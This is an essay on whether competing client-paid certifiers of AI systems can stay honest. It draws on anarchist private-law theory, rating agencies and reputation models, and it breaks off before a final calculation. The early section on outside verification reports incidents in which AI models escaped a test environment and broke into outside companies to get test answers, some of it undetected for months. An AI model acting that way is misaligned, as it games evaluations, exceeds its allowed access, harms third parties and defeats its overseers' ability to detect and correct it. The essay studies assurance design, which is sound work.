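# Competing private certifiers of AI systems: polycentric law, client-paid assurance and the record of the credit rating agencies

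## What a certifier sells and who pays for it

A certifier is an outside body that examines a product or a firm against a standard and issues a statement that other people rely on. Credit rating agencies do this for bonds, and accountants do it for company books. Legislators and some of the largest AI companies now want something similar for AI systems, and in most proposed designs the company being examined chooses and pays the certifier. Critics of the credit rating agencies blame the same arrangement for part of the ratings failure of 2008. Anarchist writers on law, however, have long argued that private firms competing for paying customers could supply courts and police without a state. If they are right, certifying software would seem an easier task for a market.

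Suppose a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) wants a certificate that its new model is safe enough to release. Three certifiers offer to do the work for about the same fee, but one tests harder than the other two and fails more models. The developer will choose one and pay its fee. Will it hire the strict certifier, and would that certifier stay strict after losing a few jobs?

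Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai, who heads a firm that sells such assessments, pointed out this gap in *Schellman CEO* (2026).

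### Why anyone wants a certificate

The developer of an AI model knows far more about it than the people who will use it. The developer has the training records, the logs and the results of tests that went badly, while a hospital or bank that buys the model has only the product and the sales material.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, based their case for outside verification on two incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, which nobody had detected at the time. Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose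 to disclose them. That fits the Anthropic case better than the OpenAI one, since Hugging Face's security staff had noticed suspicious activity on their own. Freedman and Hadfield also promote licensed verifiers, so they are not neutral. But it is hard to dispute their underlying complaint that an outsider has no independent way to tell a developer with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one.

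Careful developers also lose out when customers can't tell which AI systems are safer. Customers won't pay more for safety they can't see, so money spent on it brings in no extra business. A believable certificate would solve this by showing customers which systems are safer.

Insurers have a similar problem. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, they cannot see which models their clients run, how clients govern them, or whether the controls clients describe exist. So they cannot price moral hazard (clients take less care once insured) or adverse selection (the riskiest clients are the keenest to buy cover).

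Unlike a customer or an insurer, a bystander whose records a model steals from a third company neither bought the model nor read a certificate. A certifier helps that person by sometimes refusing certification, but only if the developer then holds back the release.

Anyone can print a certificate, so a certifier has to sell certificates that people believe. The developer is paying for the certificate's effect on other people, and it has no effect unless they believe the certifier. *Privately Produced Law* (Bell 1991) makes a similar argument about private courts. Anyone can name one party to a dispute the winner, so a private court has to sell judgments that people will respect, and it earns that respect by showing wisdom and impartiality. A certifier's reputational capital is the future profit it would lose if it became known for false certificates.

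Certifiers depend so much on being believed because readers usually cannot check their work. Buck, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, separates assessors who generate facts, for example by testing a model for dangerous capabilities, from assessors who analyse existing evidence, much of it from the developer. He also describes "evidence-laundering" (a term he does not mean as an insult and says he will probably change), in which the assessor sees private information and publishes a conclusion without the facts behind it. This protects trade secrets but leaves readers with little to go on except the assessor's reputation.

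Terms vary in this field. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems (2026)* draws on accounting to distinguish an audit, which examines a system's outcomes, usually after deployment, from assurance, which also covers the process that produced them and can run throughout development. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* uses "third-party AI assessment" for all such work. Here, "certifier" covers auditors, verifiers and rating agencies, because they all raise the same problem of who pays them.

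### Five roles

Arguments about certification often go wrong because "the customer" can mean several people. It helps to separate five roles: who writes the standard, who chooses the certifier, who pays, who relies on the result, and who is harmed if the result is wrong.

The anarchist proposal is called polycentric law, a legal order in which several suppliers of rules and enforcement compete in one territory and none has a final monopoly. In Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom* (1995), people subscribe to protection agencies, private firms that enforce their customers' rights. When customers of two agencies have a dispute, the case goes to an arbitration agency, a private court that the two firms have agreed on in advance. The court is the nearest thing to a certifier in this scheme. It writes or adopts the legal code it judges by, and its income comes from fees. Its immediate customers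 are the protection agencies, which consider what law their own subscribers would like to live under when they choose a court. Murray Rothbard, another anarchist economist, left open how courts would be paid. In the Mises Institute's edition of *For a New Liberty*, he suggests that people might pay a court a monthly premium, pay per case and recover the cost from the wrongdoer, or leave it to the police agencies to hire the courts.

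A bond rating is a letter grade, such as AAA or BBB, that estimates the relative credit risk of a bond or a borrower, according to the *Updated Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, the US securities regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation* describes the agencies' task as giving investors an informed and unbiased view of the risk that a borrower will miss its payments. The borrower usually pays for the rating, an arrangement called issuer-pays. The SEC's 2009 notice in the Federal Register distinguishes ratings paid for by the issuer, underwriter or sponsor from those paid for by subscribers.

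AI assessment does not yet have a standard form. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessors who supplement the developer's own risk assessments, partly by examining how the developer carried them out. It says developers may bring assessors in at the times and depths most likely to give a meaningful result, so the developer decides who does the examination, when it happens and how far it goes. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found AI assurance in general fragmented and largely ad hoc. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the signatories of the White House accord agreed to meet and establish standards among themselves.

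LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* examines the leading proposals for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government designates or licenses to assess AI systems or developers. It concludes that developers would typically both select and pay them. LawAI favours compulsory insurance instead, but its description of the proposals is not contentious.

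| Role | Protection agency | Bond rating | AI safety assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | The private court, which offers its legal code for sale | The rating agency | Often the developer or the assessor; no common standard yet |
| Who chooses the certifier? | The two protection agencies, in advance | The issuer, or the bank that arranges the deal | The developer |
| Who pays? | Subscribers, through their agencies | Usually the issuer; sometimes investors who subscribe | The developer, under the leading proposals |
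| Who relies on the result? | Both parties to the dispute and their agencies | Investors, and regulators who write ratings into rules | Customers, insurers, boards and governments |
| Who bears the harm if it is wrong? | The party who wrongly loses the case | Investors | Users, and bystanders who had no part in the deal |

The subscriber in the first column both pays for the judgment and is bound by it. The two sides of a dispute want opposite verdicts, and each has only half a say in choosing the court, but each has an agent to represent it in that choice. The bond investor has no agent when the issuer picks the rating agency, but can at least read the rating and decline to buy. The bystander to an AI system can do neither. An argument that works for the first column therefore needs further support before anyone applies it to the third, though this difference doesn't show that a paid AI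 certifier will be lax.

Client-paid assurance is certification in which the party being examined pays the certifier and usually chooses it. Most bond ratings and most proposals for AI certificates fit this description. Friedman's courts don't quite fit it, because neither side can hire the judge alone.

Many AI assessors are small, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that they can easily come to depend on the companies whose products they evaluate. But Buck says his organisation, Redwood, could survive losing its official relationships with developers, though it would regret the loss.

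A client may also want a certificate because a law requires or rewards it, even if readers learn nothing from it. This extra value is called a regulatory licence, and the larger it is, the less a certifier loses when people stop believing its certificates. *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted (2009)*, a law review article on the rating agencies, covers the public use of ratings as regulatory benchmarks. If a rule lets a fund hold only highly rated bonds, for example, issuers have a reason to buy a high rating even if no investor trusts it. AI certificates could acquire the same kind of value. LawAI notes that a failed California bill would have let developers earn a shield from lawsuits, and that a Connecticut pilot makes certification useful in court.

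### Shopping, catering and the race to the bottom

A client's freedom to choose its certifier can make a certificate unreliable in two ways. In shopping, the client seeks several opinions and uses only the most favourable. In catering, the certifier loosens its standard to win or keep the client. The two are easy to confuse because both leave the client with a flattering certificate, but shopping can do damage even when every certifier is honest.

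Suppose three certifiers each wrongly pass one unsafe model in ten, and their mistakes are independent. A developer with an unsafe model has a 10% chance of getting a certificate if it asks only one of them. If it can ask all three and keep quiet about refusals, its chance rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, even though no certifier has lowered its standards. If the certifiers then lower their standards to win clients, so that each passes two unsafe models in ten, the chance rises to 20% with one certifier and 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, with three.

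The 27% figure assumes that the three certifiers err independently. If they run much the same tests and miss the same dangers, the second and third opinions add little, and the figure falls towards 10%. Requiring developers to publish every refusal would help against shopping but would do much less about catering, where there may be no refusal to publish.

The conditions for shopping existed in bond ratings. *The New Rules for Credit Rating Agencies*, a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, reports the view of the SEC's economists that arrangers of structured products (securities built from pools of loans) had substantial choice over which agency rated a deal, and could also adjust its structure until it got the rating they wanted. AI developers can similarly change a model until it passes. A certifier should want this if the change makes the model safer, but the certificate serves no purpose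 if the change only makes the model better at the test.

People who expect all this to get worse over time speak of a race to the bottom: a fall in the strictness of certification caused by certifiers competing for the clients they judge. As a slogan it is nearly impossible to refute. As a claim about a particular market it makes three predictions that somebody could check:

- Certifiers become less strict as more of them enter the market.
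- Clients move from stricter certifiers to looser ones.
- Certificates become worse at predicting what happens afterwards.

A rising pass rate doesn't prove that a certifier has become less strict, because the products may have improved. A better test is to send the same product to several certifiers, or to follow one certifier before and after a rival arrives. A certifier can also become less strict without lowering its pass mark, by examining less. Desai describes an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope, tests properly within it and writes a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an assessment of the whole system. The law can also set a narrow scope. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

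Clients' moves between certifiers are observable but hard to interpret. A client may leave for a more lenient examiner, a lower price or faster service, and Friedman counts promptness among the things that a good private court would compete on. Leniency is the more likely motive when a client leaves after a bad result and gets a better one elsewhere for the same product. Bell, by contrast, expects biased courts to go out of business rather quickly. If he is right, and if the point carries over to certifiers, the entry of new certifiers should leave strictness unchanged or raise it, and some clients should pay extra for a stricter examiner.

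Prediction matters most to the people at risk. A certifier could become less strict without harming anyone by dropping a test that never caught anything. But if certified products start to fail more often, or AAA bonds start to default nearly as often as BBB bonds, readers can no longer rely on the certificate to judge risk. Outsiders can check for this only if they have a record of past certificates to compare with later events. The SEC's 2009 proposal would have required rating agencies to publish such histories for the ratings that issuers had paid for.

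The record is much thinner for AI. Bonds come due on known dates, and a missed payment is hard to hide, but a dangerous model may do no visible harm for years, or may do harm that only its developer can see, such as the break-ins that Anthropic found in its own logs months after they happened.

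## How competing private agencies would make and enforce law

David Friedman set out the best-known plan for private law in *The Machinery of Freedom*, first published in 1973. He begins with commercial arbitration, in which two firms name in their contract the private arbitrator who will hear any dispute. Friedman writes that, although the arbitrator had no police, firms historically obeyed because a firm that defied one award would struggle to get anyone to sign another contract with an arbitration clause.

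A thief and his victim have no contract, though, and an accused thief has no reason to accept any judge, since he can only lose. Friedman proposes protection agencies to solve this problem.

### The stolen television

Friedman imagines coming home to find his television gone. His agency, Tannahelp, has a camera in the living room, which shows a man named Joe Bock carrying the set out. An agent asks Joe to return it and pay ten dollars for the agency's trouble. Joe denies the theft, and the agent warns him that six large employees will collect the set in the morning. Joe replies that he has an agency too, Dawn Defense, which has promised to protect him from people who break into his house.

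The novelist Ayn Rand rejected competing agencies because she expected a war at this point. Friedman expects the two firms to work out what a war would cost. If Tannahelp sends six men and Dawn sends eight, somebody may get hurt. Both firms may then have to pay higher wages to cover the danger, and so raise their prices. Whoever won, a new firm, Murbard Ltd., would undercut them both and take their customers.

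So Tannahelp proposes arbitration. If the arbitrator clears Joe, Tannahelp pays him and Dawn an indemnity. If the arbitrator finds against him, Dawn lets Tannahelp's men take the television, because Dawn never promised to help Joe keep other people's property.

Friedman calls this arrangement makeshift. Established agencies would anticipate such disputes and agree on a court in advance, and much of his case depends on this timing. A murderer wants a lenient judge after the murder, but before any crime has happened, an agency's customers want laws that protect them. Friedman thinks this is true even of most criminals. If an agency catered to murderers, no other agency would accept its court.

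He makes a similar argument about bribes. If one agency's customers lose ten dollars a year more to burglars than a rival's customers do, they will stay only if the agency is at least ten dollars cheaper. An agency that takes bribes from burglars must therefore cut its fees by at least as much as its customers lose. It would profit only if the bribe exceeded the value of the stolen goods, in which case the burglar would lose money.

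### Law as a product

Each pair of agencies chooses its own court, so in principle each pair could have its own law. Friedman expects many courts to adopt similar codes anyway, because customers find variety confusing. Where customers want different laws, their agencies bargain.

In an example from Friedman with invented figures, two agencies have to agree on a court for murder cases between their customers. One agency's customers would pay a total of $20,000 a year for a court that uses the death penalty, and the other's would pay $40,000 a year for one that doesn't. The second agency pays the first $30,000 a year to accept a court without the death penalty.

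The second agency then raises its charges by $35,000, which leaves it $5,000 of profit and its customers $5,000 better off. The first agency cuts its charges by $25,000 and keeps $5,000. Its customers lose something they valued at $20,000, so they also gain $5,000. The deal splits the $20,000 difference between the two valuations equally among the two agencies and their two groups of customers.

Law made this way would depend on how much people are willing to pay, so a small group that cares a great deal could outbid a large group that cares a little. Friedman thinks this would favour freedom, because people will usually pay more to be left alone than their neighbours will pay to interfere with them. He also accepts that if nearly everyone hated heroin enough, the agencies would ban it. Murder would stay illegal because the victim values his life more than the murderer values killing him,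 but only if the victim has an agency to bargain for him.

Friedman answers the obvious objection that courts would sell their verdicts by arguing that a court that did so would lose its reputation for honesty and then its customers. His scheme also has a protection that he could have emphasized more, which is that both agencies in a pair must agree to use a court. If the court sells a verdict to Dawn, Tannahelp can refuse to use that court again.

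### Rothbard's legal code and his two-court rule

In *For a New Liberty*, Rothbard proposes that all courts pledge to follow one legal code. The code would forbid aggression against people and property, define property rights, and set rules of evidence and maximum punishments. Courts would compete only over procedure, such as whether to use juries. An article from the Libertarian Institute raises the question of how anyone would put a single code into effect when libertarians themselves disagree about abortion, defamation and intellectual property.

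Competing certifiers could each write their own standard, as Friedman's courts do, or they could all share one. A lax certifier that writes its own standard can publish a weak one. Under a shared standard it has to apply the rules loosely, which is harder for outsiders to see.

Rothbard also works out what happens when two courts disagree. In his example, Jones accuses Brown of robbing him and takes the case to his own court, Prudential. If Prudential acquits Brown, the case ends. If it convicts him, Brown can take the case to his own court, Metropolitan. If Metropolitan also convicts him, Prudential enforces the sentence. If Metropolitan acquits him, the case goes to an appeals judge both courts accept, whose decision is final. Rothbard's general rule makes a decision reached by any two courts binding on everyone.

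The rule prevents endless shopping for courts by stopping Brown from appealing forever. Each side chooses one court, and the two courts must then agree on any further one. A developer seeking a certificate can keep trying new certifiers unless somebody imposes a similar limit.

Rothbard argues that judges would stay honest because their livelihood would depend on a reputation for fairness. If a man accused of fraud went to a court run by his brother-in-law, other courts would ignore the verdict, so it would be worthless even to him. Rothbard adds that a court would be foolish to favour a few rich clients, because it would earn its income from a mass market, as Macy's does.

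Rothbard takes his evidence from merchants. Medieval traders had courts that could not jail anyone, and they shunned anyone who ignored a judgment. One fish wholesaler, John of Homing, sold herring by sample and delivered barrels padded with sticklebacks and rotten fish. He made good the loss because the other merchants would otherwise have stopped dealing with him. Rothbard also says that American commercial arbitration grew as fast between 1900 and 1920, before government courts enforced the awards, as it did afterwards. He concedes that a boycott would not stop a mugger or a bank robber, so the courts he proposes would also have marshals who use force.

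### A judge who keeps records

John's fellow merchants could shun him because they knew about the herring, but traders in a larger market often don't know whom to boycott. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) presents a mathematical model in which a private judge solves this problem by keeping records. The model is loosely based on the Champagne trading fairs of medieval France.

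Each trade in the model is a prisoner's dilemma. If both traders are honest, each earns 1. If one cheats an honest partner, the cheat earns α, which is more than 1, and the victim loses β. If both cheat, neither earns anything. No two traders meet twice, and nobody can see how a partner behaved before, so everyone cheats every time.

Milgrom and colleagues then add the judge:

1. Before trading, each trader can pay a fee Q to ask whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him.
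2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader who was cheated can complain, at a cost C, but only if he paid for the query first.
4. The judge finds out what happened and, if the complaint is valid, awards damages J.
5. The cheat either pays, at a cost f(J) that is at least as large as J, or refuses.
6. The judge records any refusal, and later partners who ask about the cheat will not deal honestly with him.

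The third step gives traders a selfish reason to check their partners' records. A trader who skips the query can't complain if his partner cheats him, and in the model his partner then does cheat him. These checks also deter cheating against other traders.

Honest trade can last if

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and f(C).

The discount factor, δ, is the value a trader places today on one unit of profit from his next trade. It is close to 1 when trades come often. The left side is the value of all future honest trade, after query fees. Damages must cost the cheat less than this value, or he will refuse to pay and leave the market. They must also cancel the extra profit from cheating, α − 1, and repay the victim for the cost of complaining.

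In Milgrom and colleagues' harshest example, cheating earns 7, a query costs a third of the profit from an honest trade, a complaint costs 3, and half of any damages is lost in the transfer. If δ is 0.9, future trade is worth ⅔ × 9 = 6. A judgment that costs the cheat 6 cancels his gain over honest trade and gives the victim 3, exactly the cost of the complaint, so honest trade only just survives.

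All this assumes an honest judge. Milgrom and colleagues then let the judge demand bribes from honest traders by threatening to report a false unpaid judgment. A trader who pays once expects the judge to return before every later trade and take all the profit. So he refuses, skips the query and loses one trade. The judge loses a fee and gains nothing, so he has no reason to make the threat. The prospect of losing each trader's repeat business deters him, even if no other trader hears about the demand.

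This works if α ≤ 1 + (1 − Q)(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ), which rearranges to

α − Q ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ).

The left side is roughly what a trader could make by paying a token bribe, cheating his partner and never trading honestly again. The right side is again the value of future trade. This test is slightly harder to pass than the first. In the example above, the left side is about 6.67 and the right side is 6, so the defence against extortion fails even though honest trade would have survived under an honest judge. The traders would need a δ of about 0.91 instead of 0.90.

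Another kind of bribe matters more for certification. A trader with an unpaid judgment could pay the judge to hide it, cheat his next partner, and share the proceeds with the judge. Milgrom and colleagues think this is probably the hardest case to deter, and they do not solve it. The trader and the judge both gain, and the next victim doesn't know there is anything to complain about. A developer that pays for a clean certificate on an unsafe model is like this trader. The case they do solve corresponds to a certifier that threatens to fail a safe model unless the developer pays extra.

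The payments also differ. A trader in the model pays to learn about somebody else, so he wants the record to be accurate, whereas a developer under client-paid assurance pays for a statement about itself.

The history behind the model is in dispute. Edwards and Ogilvie's *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* found that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs, and that the fairs rose and declined with the public authorities' policies. Even Milgrom and colleagues describe officials who controlled entry and locked up merchants caught cheating. This doesn't affect the mathematics, but it removes what would have been the model's best real example.

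### Would one agency take over?

Milgrom and colleagues also point out that a reputation system works better when it covers more traders, because a merchant could otherwise cheat at a small fair and return to Champagne with his reputation intact. If one large system works better than several small ones, competition between systems may not last.

In a related argument, the philosopher Robert Nozick concluded in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a minimal state could arise from competing protection agencies without anyone planning it or violating anyone's rights. When two agencies fight, one may keep winning, and the loser's customers then move to the winner. Or each may be stronger in its own district, and the customers sort themselves by territory. Or the two may be evenly matched, tire of fighting and agree on a common court of appeal. In each case, nearly everyone in an area ends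 up under one agency or one federation of agencies. The dominant agency then stops outsiders from enforcing their rights by methods it considers unreliable, and compensates them by protecting them.

Friedman rejects the claim that the strongest agency would always win. He argues that an agency that settled its disputes by fighting would fail as a business however many battles it won, because battles are expensive and customers don't want them near their homes. Judging by existing police forces, he also thinks an agency protecting a million people would be far too large to be efficient, and he guesses that the territory of the United States would support closer to 10,000 agencies than 3. In Liberty Matters' *Anarchy and Violence* (2013) he added that the agencies should find it easy to avoid violence by bargaining, because they would deal with each other repeatedly.

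That is a good reply to Nozick's first route, in which one agency wins its fights. It does little against the third, in which agencies agree on a common court, because Friedman himself recommends such agreements.

### Would the agencies form a cartel?

In *Law as a Public Good* (1992), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that protection agencies could sustain a cartel more easily than firms in most industries, where members cheat on the agreed price and new firms undercut it. A supermarket can cut its prices without its rivals' help, but a protection agency can't offer peaceful settlements unless other agencies agree to arbitrate with it. Cowen therefore calls protection a network industry. In his view, if the agencies can shut out an outlaw that refuses to arbitrate, they can also shut out a newcomer that charges less.

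According to Cowen, Friedman (1994) replied in *Law as a Private Good* that the agencies need not act together against outlaws, because a firm that settles its conflicts by violence will go out of business on its own. Cowen doubted this in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, arguing that a firm that promised never to hand over its guilty customers might attract plenty of business unless the other firms punished it together. He was not reassured by a large number of agencies either, because he thought what mattered was the number of independent sources of final arbitration, and he expected few.

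Caplan (1993), in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, objected that firms could keep up a boycott of outlaws and still fail to keep up one against a cheap and peaceful newcomer. Firms avoid outlaws without being forced to, because dealing with them is dangerous. But each firm that boycotts the newcomer gives up a profitable deal for the benefit of the whole industry. Caplan also expected protection to be a weak network. Most crime is local, so twenty agencies in Los Angeles could make separate agreements with each other and would rarely need to deal with agencies in Boston.

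Caplan and Stringham (2003), in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, developed this into a distinction between cooperation that enforces itself and cooperation that doesn't. They also looked at real networks, and a blog post, *In Pre-Antitrust U.S. Banking, Networks (Clearinghouses) Arose* (2020), quotes their passages on early American banking. Banks joined clearinghouses that tested applicants, examined members regularly and could expel them. In New England, the Suffolk Bank ran a similar club. Some members resented its rules and high-handedness and set up a rival, and many of Suffolk's clients moved to the rival when it opened in 1858.

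For Caplan and Stringham, the Suffolk case shows that members can escape a domineering network. It could also suggest a problem for certification. A clearinghouse that examines its members is a kind of certifier, and if members can leave because the rules are too tight, they can also leave because the examination is too strict. The passages show that clients could move, but not whether the new bank was laxer.

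Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, conceded that forming a cartel takes more cooperation than setting up arbitration, but they thought the gap was smaller than Caplan and Stringham supposed. A network of agencies has to decide who belongs, who may arbitrate, and when to expel a member. If a new agency enters the market, the network can forbid its members to arbitrate with the newcomer, expel any that do, and stop hiring arbitrators who take such cases. A member that would have gained from a quiet deal with the newcomer then risks losing its place in the network. Members may also want to stand firm for their own sake, since an agency that backs down can lose customers to one that doesn't.

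Cowen and Sutter's real-world example is the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which runs much of American college sport. Colleges formed it in the early 1900s to limit violence in football. In 1952 it adopted penalties for colleges that paid their players. Cowen and Sutter regard it as a cartel that holds down athletes' pay.

Caplan's distinction seems right to me but doesn't settle the matter, because the threat of expulsion can give a firm a selfish reason to join a boycott that would otherwise hurt it. The strength of that threat depends on how badly a firm does outside the network. Theory can't determine that, and the examples are mixed. Hanson (2000), in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, shared Caplan's hope that the network would be weak, but thought even a small chance of severe collusion would deter most people. He proposed private law with a government that handles antitrust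 and national defence.

### What a market in certificates would have to share

Private courts stay honest in these schemes because people with opposed interests have to agree on which court to use, but a developer can choose its certifier without anyone else's agreement.

Friedman's agencies choose their court before anyone is accused. A developer that hires a certifier after training a model may already know where the model is weak, and can choose a certifier with those weaknesses in mind. It could reduce this advantage by publicly contracting to use one certifier for all its models over the next five years. But it would still know that it would always be the one examined, whereas customers of Friedman's agencies may be accusers in one case and defendants in the next.

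Unlike protection agencies, certifiers mostly don't depend on their rivals. A certifier can issue certificates whether or not other certifiers respect them, so rivals can't discipline it by refusing to deal with it. For the same reason, Cowen's worry about collusion applies less to certifiers. If insurers or governments accepted certificates only from members of an association, that discipline would become possible and collusion would be a greater concern. The association could expel lax certifiers, but it could also keep out newcomers that were cheaper or stricter than its members.

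Rothbard's comparison with Macy's holds only if a court has many small customers. A court with thousands of subscribers would lose little income by offending one of them. There are few frontier developers, and a certifier with six clients of equal size would lose a sixth of its income if one left.

The victims in all these examples also know that they have been harmed. Friedman can see that his television is gone, and the cheated merchant can smell that the herring is bad. The judge in the model of Milgrom and colleagues then establishes the truth without error. Reputation can discipline a certifier in the same way only if the people who relied on a false certificate learn that it was false while the certifier still has future business to lose.

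## Why a paid certifier might stay honest

Defenders of private certification think that the threat of losing future business is usually enough to keep a certifier honest. A certifier that loses its good name has almost nothing left to sell, while a carmaker in the same position still owns factories and cars. After one exposed lie, a certifier could lose every client, including those it had judged honestly, and few fees would be worth that risk.

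Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, made the general argument in "The Assault on Integrity", a 1963 essay that appeared in a collection by Ayn Rand. In the passages The Undercurrent quotes, he counts reputation as an asset, like a firm's plant and equipment, because the market values a business by its power to make money. He concludes that because a reputation takes years of excellent work to build, a firm can't risk it on one inferior product and wouldn't be tempted by a "quick killing".

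Greenspan also thought that government regulation weakened this discipline. *Reputations* (Steve, 1996), a post to a cypherpunk mailing list, quotes his example of a securities dealer who quickly meets the regulator's requirements, looks respectable and then fleeces the public. Greenspan argues that in an unregulated market the dealer would have needed years of honest trading before many investors trusted him. *Alan Greenspan, Meet Reality (Part II)* (Hurd, 2009) quotes his further point that nothing guarantees a government inspector's integrity. That is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that a public examiner must be more honest than a paid one, but it doesn't show that the paid one is honest.

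Greenspan kept this view of reputation for decades. In a speech published by the Federal Reserve Board (2004), he still called a corporation's reputation an exceptionally important market value. But in October 2008 he told the U.S. Congress that he was in "shocked disbelief" because lenders' self-interest had failed to protect their shareholders. Economic Sociology and Political Economy's *Alan Greenspan's Flaw, Illusions and Mumbling* (2026) reproduces the exchange in which he agreed that his ideology had not been working. He was talking about lenders, but a certifier's reputation also belongs to its owners, and if a bank's managers can fail to protect the owners' capital, a certifier's managers can fail to protect its reputation.

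### Why the seller ends up paying

In *The demand for and supply of assurance* (2016, first published in 2001), the economist Daniel Klein explains why certifiers so often work for the seller. He starts from a game in which a buyer decides whether to trust a seller's promise. If she trusts him and he keeps his promise, each gains 1. If he cheats, he gains W and she loses 1. If she walks away, neither gains anything. A buyer who suspects that W is greater than 1 walks away, even from an honest seller. Buyers therefore want assurance as well as the product, and Klein expects entrepreneurs to make money by supplying that assurance.

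A firm that tests products can charge buyers for its findings only if it can stop them from passing the findings on. Credit bureaus can do this because each report covers a different borrower. *Consumer Reports*, the American product-testing magazine, relies largely on legal protection. But findings about a standard product spread easily, so a firm that tries to sell them to buyers may go broke. When a firm can't make enough money from buyers, Klein writes, it works for the sellers instead.

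On this account, sellers pay because information is hard to sell to buyers, so the arrangement need not result from corruption. The account fits AI well, since a verdict on a model that millions of people use would soon be public. However, Klein also says that a seller will publicise a favourable verdict widely. A seller has no such reason to publish an unfavourable one, so it can keep that verdict quiet and shop for a better one from another certifier.

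Klein's examples of certifiers that work for sellers include Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical products for their manufacturers, and the rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's. He anticipates the objection that a certifier only moves the problem, because buyers must then trust the certifier instead of the seller. He replies that UL would lose a great deal if it compromised its integrity, and that competition tends to shift assurance to whoever can give it most credibly. This is a reason to trust UL more than an unknown maker of microwave ovens, but it doesn't establish how much UL stands to lose or how much a manufacturer might offer it.

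*The Sensible Alternative* applies the same argument to medicines, proposing that voluntary marks replace compulsory approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. Its model is electronics, where manufacturers may sell without the UL mark but shops prefer products that carry it. The proposal relies on lawsuits as well as reputation, since people harmed by a bad drug could still sue. If a certifier of AI systems faced no risk of legal liability, its reputation would have to provide a larger part of its incentive to stay honest.

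### The premium that makes honesty pay

Greenspan and Daniel Klein both assume that a good reputation is worth more than a profitable lie. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), Benjamin Klein and Leffler worked out when this is true. In their model, no court enforces promises, and buyers can't judge high quality before they buy. But buyers talk to each other freely, so a firm that cheats one customer loses them all by the next period.

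Even this is not enough to keep firms honest. In a perfectly competitive market, the price falls to the cost of production, so an honest firm can expect no extra profit in the future. A firm that cheats therefore makes one large profit and gives up nothing. Buyers foresee this and will pay only for the lowest quality, so firms make nothing better.

Klein and Leffler's remedy is a higher price. Suppose, with invented figures, that a good pair of boots costs $100 to make and a shoddy pair that looks identical costs $60. At a price of $100, an honest bootmaker earns nothing extra, while a cheat gains $40 a pair for one year. Now suppose that buyers pay a premium, P, on top of the $100. If the interest rate is r, the honest maker's premium is worth P/r today, because it continues for ever. The cheat earns P + 40 once, which is worth (P + 40)/(1 + r). Honesty pays if

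P/r ≥ (P + 40)/(1 + r), which simplifies to P ≥ 40r.

At 5% interest, the premium needs to be only $2 a pair. A small premium can therefore outweigh a large temptation if buyers find out quickly. If they took ten years to notice that the boots were shoddy, the premium would have to be about $25 (40 × (1.05¹⁰ − 1)).

This assumes that the cheat sells no more boots than before. Klein and Leffler let the cheat increase its output, and still expect that some premium will usually be high enough to deter cheating. At 5% interest, their condition fails only if the cheat's extra output would be more than about twenty times an honest firm's total output.

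Klein and Leffler argue that new firms can't win customers by undercutting the premium, because buyers would realise that a firm charging the lower price would do better to cheat. Firms compete instead by spending money on things that become worthless if they lose their reputation, such as a logo or an expensive sign. This spending uses up the extra profit, but it also works like collateral, because a firm that cheats loses what it spent. A certifier's reputational capital is the same kind of collateral.

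The bond is weaker when a firm expects to close soon. If everyone knows which year will be a firm's last, it will cheat in that year, so buyers won't pay a premium then. The firm therefore has no future premium to protect in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. The premium can survive if buyers know only that the firm will close some day. A certifier that privately expects to run out of money next year is more dangerous, because readers still trust it even though it has little future income to lose by cheating.

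Unlike a dishonest bootmaker, who cheats paying customers, a dishonest certifier cheats readers who paid it nothing. The bond can still work indirectly. *Intermediaries Revisited*, Barnett's 2012 law article on certification markets, cites Victor Goldberg's argument that a good accountant can charge clients more because its name helps them sell their securities at a higher price. If investors stop believing the accountant, clients get nothing for the higher fee and leave.

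Several U.S. federal courts have accepted this reasoning, according to Barnett. They dismissed investors' claims that outside auditors had helped a client commit fraud, on the ground that no auditor would rationally risk its reputation for one client. To avoid dismissal, the investors would have needed evidence that the auditor actually knew about the fraud.

Philip Laskawy, a former global chairman of the accounting firm Ernst & Young, defended auditors in a similar way when critics objected to the consulting fees they earned from the companies they audited. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Do High Consulting Fees Compromise the Independence of CPA Firms*, he accepts that such fees may look like a conflict of interest, but says partners would generally never approve something improper for a large fee because the firm's reputation is too important. He was not a neutral source, given his former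 position, and "generally" allows for exceptions.

### How likely exposure has to be

In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers always find out about cheating, and no single buyer matters much to the firm. But a certifier may have a few large clients and a fair chance of getting away with a lie. The following calculation adapts their idea to that case. It is only an illustration, and none of these writers proposed it.

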